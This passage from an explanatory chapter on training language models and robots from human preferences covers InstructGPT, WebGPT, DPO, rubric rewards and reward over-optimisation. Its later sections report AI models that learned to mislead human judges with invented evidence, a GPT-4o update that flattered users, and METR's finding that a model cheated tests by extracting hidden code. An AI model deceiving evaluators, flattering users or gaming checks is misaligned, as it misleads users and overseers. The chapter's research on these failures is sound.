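3. The imitation-trained model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts and improved by RL on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty. This step needed no human labels.

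Ranking saves the judges time, because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 compared pairs. With four to nine answers per prompt, 33,000 prompts give between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But the pairs overlap, since each answer in a set of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, much as AlphaGo's value network did with positions from the same game. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step stopped the overfitting.

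The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text, while the judges assessed how well each model did what the user wanted, so this preference doesn't mean the small model knew more. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons against a version trained only by imitation, and this result is a better measure of what the rankings and RL added.

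Many of the judges had also supplied the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT because it had learned their tastes. But newly hired contractors preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation. Still, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 70% of the time. A reward model can't predict people's choices much more accurately than this when people disagree about which answer is better.

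Ouyang and colleagues also changed their instructions to the contractors, who put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The model was therefore rewarded for being helpful in cases where the evaluators preferred caution.

Ouyang and colleagues ran the first stage for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The loss on held-out answers began to rise after one pass, but they continued because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. In the mathematics experiments by Ding and colleagues, by contrast, the best time to start RL was around when held-out loss stopped falling. In open-ended writing, a model can become worse at predicting one person's exact wording while writing answers that people like more.

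Reinforcement learning lowered performance on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in training on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these declines, and people liked the answers just as much.

### Answers better than the demonstrators'

In *WebGPT*, a few months earlier, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-3 couldn't initially use the browser's commands, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of searching, quoting useful passages and writing an answer. People then made about 21,500 comparisons between model answers. Each answer came with the passages it relied on, so judges could check its claims without researching the question themselves.

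The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward-model score. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A faithful copy of the demonstrators should score 50%. Nakano and colleagues note that imitation might score higher by removing noise, as it did for the chess networks that outplayed their teachers.

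Comparisons allow a larger gain because people can recognise better answers than they would write. If the copy wrote exactly as well as the demonstrators and the reward model always picked the best answer, the best of 64 would beat a single demonstrator's answer in 64 cases out of 65, because each of the 65 answers would be equally likely to be the best. The actual figure was 56%, presumably because the copy was weaker than the demonstrators and the reward model made mistakes.

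Most of the improvement came from selection. The system that picked from 64 answers beat the model trained only to imitate demonstrations 68% of the time, while a model trained by RL beat it 58% of the time. Adding RL to selection did not help significantly. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection did better because the system could visit many more websites before choosing. But selection required writing 64 answers to every question, whereas RL does most of its computation during training. RL was therefore more useful when the system had less computing power for each answer.

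WebGPT beat its demonstrators on these questions but did worse than people on a test built around common misconceptions, where 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

InstructGPT and WebGPT both needed a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that a developer can train the policy on the comparisons directly. Their derivation starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem, with the normaliser $Z$ written out:

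$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

Calculating $Z$ would mean scoring every possible answer to the prompt, which is impractical for a language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same $Z$, and it cancels:

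$$r(y_1)-r(y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}$$

The right side contains only probabilities that language models can calculate. In the earlier three-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy moved answer A from 0.70 to 0.45 and answer B from 0.29 to 0.50. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a reward difference of about 0.5, the difference the example started with.

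DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance of each choice is 50%. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and takes larger steps on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow 22,026-fold before the predicted preference reaches 73%. A small $\beta$ therefore permits large changes, as it does in RL.

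The loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. It can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops proportionally more, and the lost probability then moves to answers that nobody compared.

DPO is much simpler than the full procedure because it doesn't sample new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or improved on RL in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

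### Why judging may be easier to learn than producing

A separate reward model seems unnecessary if DPO solves the same problem. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove that training with or without one leads to the same policy under ideal conditions, where the policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The reward model can't add information about what people want, because it learns from the same comparisons.

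In practice, training a reward model first often works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested this on language models that summarised Reddit posts. Their offline method ran DPO on the original comparisons. Their online method trained a reward model on those comparisons, had the policy write 25 new summaries of each post, and then ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. Both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same training settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap was about the same for different amounts of comparison data.

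Several obvious explanations for the online method's advantage didn't fit. Both methods took the same number of training steps. Nearly tripling the online data barely helped, so the advantage probably didn't come from having more samples. The online method also improved a DPO-trained policy when all the original comparisons came from a single model, so the reward model didn't need unusually varied data.

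Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right direction from every position. The reward model can therefore learn from fewer human comparisons, and RL can then use computing power to search for a policy that the reward model scores highly.

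DPO scores an answer by adding up a term for each token, so it has to learn how good each next token is, given everything that might follow. This is harder than learning to score only whole answers, as a reward model does, just as a casual player would find it harder to judge a game of noughts and crosses after a single move than when it is finished.

If this explanation is right, the online method should lose its advantage when producing an output is as easy as judging one. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where the online method gained at most about 1 percentage point. They then changed the reward to measure how closely the wording matched a human-written reference summary. A reward model could judge this well only if it had learned the reference text, and a policy that had learned that text could write it out. The online method gave no improvement in this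 test.

The two-word result might only mean that there was little room to write a better summary. The reference test is stronger evidence, because another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, which shows that the policy could still improve. In the ordinary summarisation task, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost equally good answers, which also suggests that judging was simpler than writing. But all these experiments used summarisation, and the online method used DPO on new samples instead of the policy-gradient RL in InstructGPT. The results support using a separate reward model more directly than any particular RL algorithm.

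For short outputs, DPO is a reasonable first choice because it takes less compute. A separate reward model is more likely to be worth training when people can easily judge a finished answer but would find it hard to produce one themselves.

### Using experts to write rubrics

Judging professional work can require an expert. Developers can ask experts to write demonstrations, grade answers or draft a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A grade applies to only one answer, but a language model can use a rubric to score as many answers as reinforcement learning requires.

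For the student's email about a late assignment, a rubric might give 1 point for an apology, 2 for proposing a specific deadline and 1 for a polite tone. A polite apology with no deadline would earn 2 of 4 points, or 0.5. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a checkable reward as a rubric with a single criterion, such as whether the answer matches the correct one. GRPO can use either kind of score, but a rubric gives partial credit, so it can distinguish a nearly complete email from a useless one even if both would fail a pass/fail check.

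*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes a study in which training with checkable rewards on closed problems and rubric rewards on open-ended questions worked better than training with either reward alone. This is evidence that the two can complement each other, but the combined training also covered a wider range of questions, which may account for some of the gain. The survey also cites a study that used rubrics to penalise false steps in mathematical solutions that would have passed a check of the final answer.

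Researchers are extending the idea to other kinds of work. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use feedback from subject experts to build rewards for AI agents. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) aims to exploit the gap between judging work and producing it in tasks without checkable answers.

A rubric can only contain what experts manage to put into words. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a report by the investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines, gives some evidence about how much that is. The researchers tested five models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families on six tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor or finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. Bridgewater's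 investors supplied the correct labels.

The models averaged 46% to 50% accuracy with a prompt that only stated the task, and 74% to 78% with instructions written by experts. Some of the gain came from the experts improving the question itself. For news articles, they replaced the choice between "relevant" and "irrelevant" with three labels, so that a model could mark a small company's share offering as relevant but uninteresting. Automatic methods for improving the prompts brought no further gain.

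Su and colleagues report that a model trained on investors' labels beat all five at a fraction of the cost, and conclude that the most important judgements are often the hardest to explain. But better instructions produced a gain of 24 to 32 points, which suggests that experts can explain much of what they do. Some of the remaining errors may be cases on which investors disagree. If a second investor matched the labels only 80% of the time, a model that matched them 78% of the time would already do almost as well as that investor.

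Both companies have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service used for the training, and Bridgewater chose the tasks, supplied the labels and built the model. The test shows how well a model can learn one firm's preferences, which is useful to that firm, but it doesn't show that the model has better financial judgement in general. Another firm could label the same articles differently and still make good investments.

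These tasks are also easier to train on than most professional writing, because once an investor has labelled a document, a program can check whether a model's label matches. There is no single correct way to write a long report, so the reward still depends on a rubric or on someone's judgement of the whole.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Folding a shirt is another task that people can judge more easily than they can describe in code. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned household and factory tasks. The model takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs arm movements.

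1. The model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. A separate value network learns to predict how long each task will take to finish.
2. The model learns to imitate demonstrations of the chosen task.
3. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator takes control to correct a mistake.
4. The value network trains on all the data collected for the task, including failures.
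5. The model trains again on the same data, with a label showing whether each action went better than expected. Steps 3 to 5 can then repeat.

The reward is −1 for every step before the end, with a large extra penalty for failure. If the value network predicts 100 steps to completion and, ten steps later, predicts 80 more, the robot has saved ten steps. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 130, it has lost 40 steps.

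During training, the model receives the text "Advantage: positive" with actions that do well enough by this measure and "Advantage: negative" with the others. When the robot is working, the developer always supplies the positive label. In the noughts-and-crosses example, the program would train on all ten games, with the corner moves marked negative and the side moves marked positive. If asked for a positive move, it would then choose a side. So the model can learn from bad attempts without repeating them.

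| Task | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with them | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

The final system more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and a more varied laundry task. Success rates were above 90% on every main task except the varied laundry. In box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round before rising in the second.

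Extra data alone doesn't explain the gains. Amin and colleagues used the same robot data with two other training methods, PPO and a form of imitation that gave more weight to better actions, and neither improved much on the imitation-trained policy. But this comparison covered only the T-shirt and shorts task, and the company ran its own tests.

The human corrections are similar to DAgger's expert labels, but they aren't always ideal. Amin and colleagues point out that taking control disrupts the attempt, that operators vary in quality, and that corrections don't teach the robot to work faster, but they still mark every corrected action as positive. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) instead uses corrections to show how to recover from failure, without assuming that every corrected action is good. That is safer if an operator might recover from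 a failure but fold the shirt badly.

### Why robots depend more on imitation

R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers. One robot would take about 34 years to make that many attempts at folding a T-shirt, at the time limit of 200 seconds each. The T-shirt test with the collar facing up needed 1,200 attempts, or at most 67 hours of robot time, not counting the work of putting the shirt back. The review *Physical AI* (2026) also cites the risks of wear, damage and injury, and concludes that large-scale random exploration is generally impractical on physical robots.

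More of the learning therefore has to come from imitation than in Go or mathematics. If a useful new method succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of it succeeding even once in 600 attempts is only 45%. RL can still make an existing method faster and more reliable, which is mostly what it did for π\*0.6. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system explores only through chance variation and human corrections, and that people still have to label attempts and reset the scene.

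Using more robots shortens the wait. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained a single pretrained policy on experience from 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries. The policy improved through its own attempts and human corrections, reaching an average success rate of 95%, with the largest gains on tasks that took three to five minutes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this approach to as many as 96 robots without further demonstrations or corrections from experts. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer general-purpose model from Physical Intelligence.

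Training on several tasks at once can spread the effort further if the skills carry over to new tasks. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. One method trained the robot to imitate only its successful attempts. Two others trained a critic, a network that predicts how well an action will turn out. One of these used the critic to choose among proposed actions, and the other used it to train the policy.

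All three methods improved performance on some unseen tasks when training was varied enough, but the methods with a critic improved it substantially more. Using the critic to train the policy worked best. The number of training tasks mattered, and so did the variety of solutions they required, because practising one kind of movement in many places teaches less than practising several kinds.

This experiment may not be further evidence that learning to judge is easier than learning to act, because its critic judges individual actions, and Swamy and colleagues consider learning to do that about as hard as learning the policy. The critic may have helped simply because it learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones, while the imitation method discarded the failures.

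## Recognising a policy that exploits its reward

A rising reward shows that a policy is getting better at earning reward. Early in training, the policy is usually getting better at the task too, because the reward ranks most ordinary answers correctly. Later, the policy may be able to earn more only by finding answers that the reward overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. A good answer and a mediocre one each have a 49% chance, and a bad one has a 2% chance. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, which might be credit for sounding confident. If the spurious score is 1 for the bad answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The exact solution to the KL-penalised problem then gives these results.

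| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Chance of the bad answer | Average reward | Average true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts from the mediocre answer to the good one. Once the mediocre answer is rare, the policy can increase its reward only by giving the bad one. Testing the reward on the original policy's answers would probably miss the problem, because 96% of randomly sampled pairs don't include the bad answer.

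An error that raises every answer's reward equally does no such harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes many measurements, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

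1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these choices.
3. A policy improved its score from one of the smaller models, either by RL or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.
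4. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest, with a score of 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the small model's top choice was a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Gold scores follow a smooth curve as the number of answers grows only when averaged over many questions. For this riddle, the top choice of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model also scored well.

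With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ the later decline, and each method has its own values. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives a peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$, with a gain of $a^2/(4b)$, and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for RL, with a gain of $be^{a/b-1}$.

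A developer can estimate the RL peak before reaching it. Dividing the RL formula by $d$ gives $R/d = a - b\log d$, a straight line in $\log d$, so two checkpoints determine both coefficients. Suppose the gain measured by fresh ratings is 0.72 at a divergence of 4 and 0.84 at a divergence of 9. The distances $d$ are the square roots of the divergences, 2 and 3, so $R/d$ is 0.36 and 0.28. This gives $b \approx 0.2$ and $a \approx 0.5$, and the peak is at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$.

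| KL divergence | 4 | 9 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true score | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.42 |

The prediction is sensitive to noise. If the second rating had been 0.87 instead of 0.84, the predicted peak would have moved from a divergence of 20 to 35. A developer should therefore fit the line to several checkpoints and keep rating new ones as training approaches the predicted peak.

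Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the decline was slower. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

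RL diverged far more than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so we can't infer a safe divergence limit for one method from the limit for the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the reward doesn't explain the decline. If the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of reward brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the reward but doesn't fall.

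### What later studies add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its choices had 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified model where the true rewards follow a bell curve, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

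$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further divergence brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy: under this formula, doubling the peak gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak for the smallest reward model. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the square-root form. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy with RL. Since RL uses divergence less efficiently, a developer can't take $\log M$ as the limit for an RL run.

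The pattern also appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality.

All these studies measure quality with another model. They show how a policy exploits the difference between a small reward model and a better one, but they can't show what happens when people themselves prefer the wrong answer.

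### What is being exploited

A policy can exploit errors in a reward model, weaknesses in human judges, or flaws in an automatic check. The training reward rises in all three cases, so a developer needs other measurements to tell them apart.

| What the policy exploits | Fresh human ratings | Independent test of the task |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's errors | Fall | Falls |
| The judges' weaknesses | Rise | Stays flat or falls |
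| An automatic check | Depend on whether people inspect the work | Stays flat or falls |

The frozen reward models in the Atari study belong in the top row, because a person watching the game could see that the policy was playing badly. It is harder to detect when human judges have been misled, because the usual way to check a reward model is to ask people.

### Answers that persuade without being right

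In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and judges with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests.

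The reward for the reading task came from a model of human judgements. One version learned from judgements of similar arguments, and another from general preferences collected by the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the few simple tests people usually wrote.

| | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RL | Wrong answers approved after RL |
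|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward from similar judgements, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

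After training, the reading model was better at inventing convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than RL in general, caused the problem.

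The time limits were short and the models had about 7 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size in other settings. The programming reward was also deliberately weak. But the general-preference reward in the reading experiment was trained on data from a widely used source, and nobody had designed it to encourage deception.

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

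OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update made its model more flattering. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI released the changes together, so the account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

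The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The release process had no test specifically for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Collecting more ratings of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem, because the ratings measured whether people liked an answer, and people often like agreement.

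### Passing the test without doing the task

Confident writing doesn't affect the result of an automatic check, but the check covers only what its designer thought to test. For example, a program can pass by reading the expected output from a file. If that program gets full marks, RL makes the behaviour more likely, just as it would for a genuine solution.

The same behaviour can distort measurements of a finished model. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it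 had tested with the same agent software.

METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
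| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate for the same model is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the estimates a robust measurement. METR also suggests that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. The report describes behaviour during testing and doesn't identify which part of training caused it. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

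A developer can look for this behaviour during training by comparing scores on the tests used as the reward with scores on a second set that the model can't access. A growing gap is a warning sign. The developer should also read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, especially after a sudden improvement, because a cheat that defeats both sets of tests won't produce a gap.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

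**Fresh labels during training.** New comparisons cover the answers the policy has recently learned to give. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into $k$ rounds and using a new reward model in each should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gain. In the worked example, two rounds would add about 0.6 at the old peak. This assumes the coefficients stay the same in every round.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold model supplying the labels. With one round, the gold score became negative once the divergence passed about 200. With four, it stayed positive when each round restarted from the SFT model, but the gains shrank after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Continuing from the previous round's policy was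 risky, because a policy that had over-optimised often failed to recover even with a better reward model. The models were small, with about 410 million parameters in the largest policy.

How well a KL penalty works depends on the reference policy and the chosen weight. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. It gave no better result at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Early stopping is simpler if the developer has a trustworthy score for choosing the checkpoint.

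A policy can exploit its reward even when its KL divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and tested it on 84 others. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the reward rose while accuracy fell from 50% (42 correct answers) to 33% (28). The logged KL divergence, which may be a per-token average, was still below 0.01, so a developer watching only that number would have had no warning.

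An answer that exploits an error in one reward model may not score highly under others. Suppose five reward models each give an ordinary answer a score of 2, while four give a strange answer 1 and the fifth gives it 9. The strange answer has the higher average score, 2.6 to 2, but the ordinary answer has the higher minimum, 2 to 1.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from different random starting points on the same comparisons, a quarter of which were deliberately mislabelled. With a single reward model, RL needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which noticeably reduced performance. Using the lowest of the five scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, prevented over-optimisation with a KL penalty of only 0.01 and no notable loss of performance.

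An ensemble of reward models can't correct errors that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their final training. But every member still gave some exploits high scores.

**Held-out human evaluation.** People who didn't supply the training labels can regularly compare the policy's answers with the SFT model's. This is the most direct test for a reward model's errors, because the ratings fall when the policy exploits those errors. The evaluation should also test for known problems, such as agreeing with a user's false statement. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour even when user tests look good.

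### When judges can't tell good work from bad

Collecting new labels doesn't help if the judges make the same mistake each time. It may make the problem worse, since each new reward model learns to reward the latest persuasive errors. Several reward models trained on those labels will all reward the same mistake. Ordinary held-out evaluation will also miss it, even with new judges, if they have the same time limits and rely on the same shortcuts.

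A KL limit and early stopping can still reduce the damage, because they restrict how far the policy moves towards whatever persuades people. But developers can't use misleading ratings to decide where to set the limit or when to stop.

The developer needs evidence that the ordinary judges don't have, such as an answer key, a test of the result in use, or experts with enough time to check the work. In the reading task, the correct answers came from three to five people working without a time limit. In practice, the developer can mix problems with known answers into the judges' work and track how often the judges approve wrong answers. If that rate rises during training, the policy is becoming more persuasive, and higher approval is no longer good evidence of progress.

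When an automatic check determines the reward, more ratings help only if people inspect how the model obtained its result. Repairing the check and counting detected cheating as failure remove the reward for known exploits, but can also favour cheating that nobody detects. METR considers OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning a good safety practice, because such training could encourage a model to hide its intentions. It also warns that if future models show far less visible misconduct, they may have learned to evade detection.
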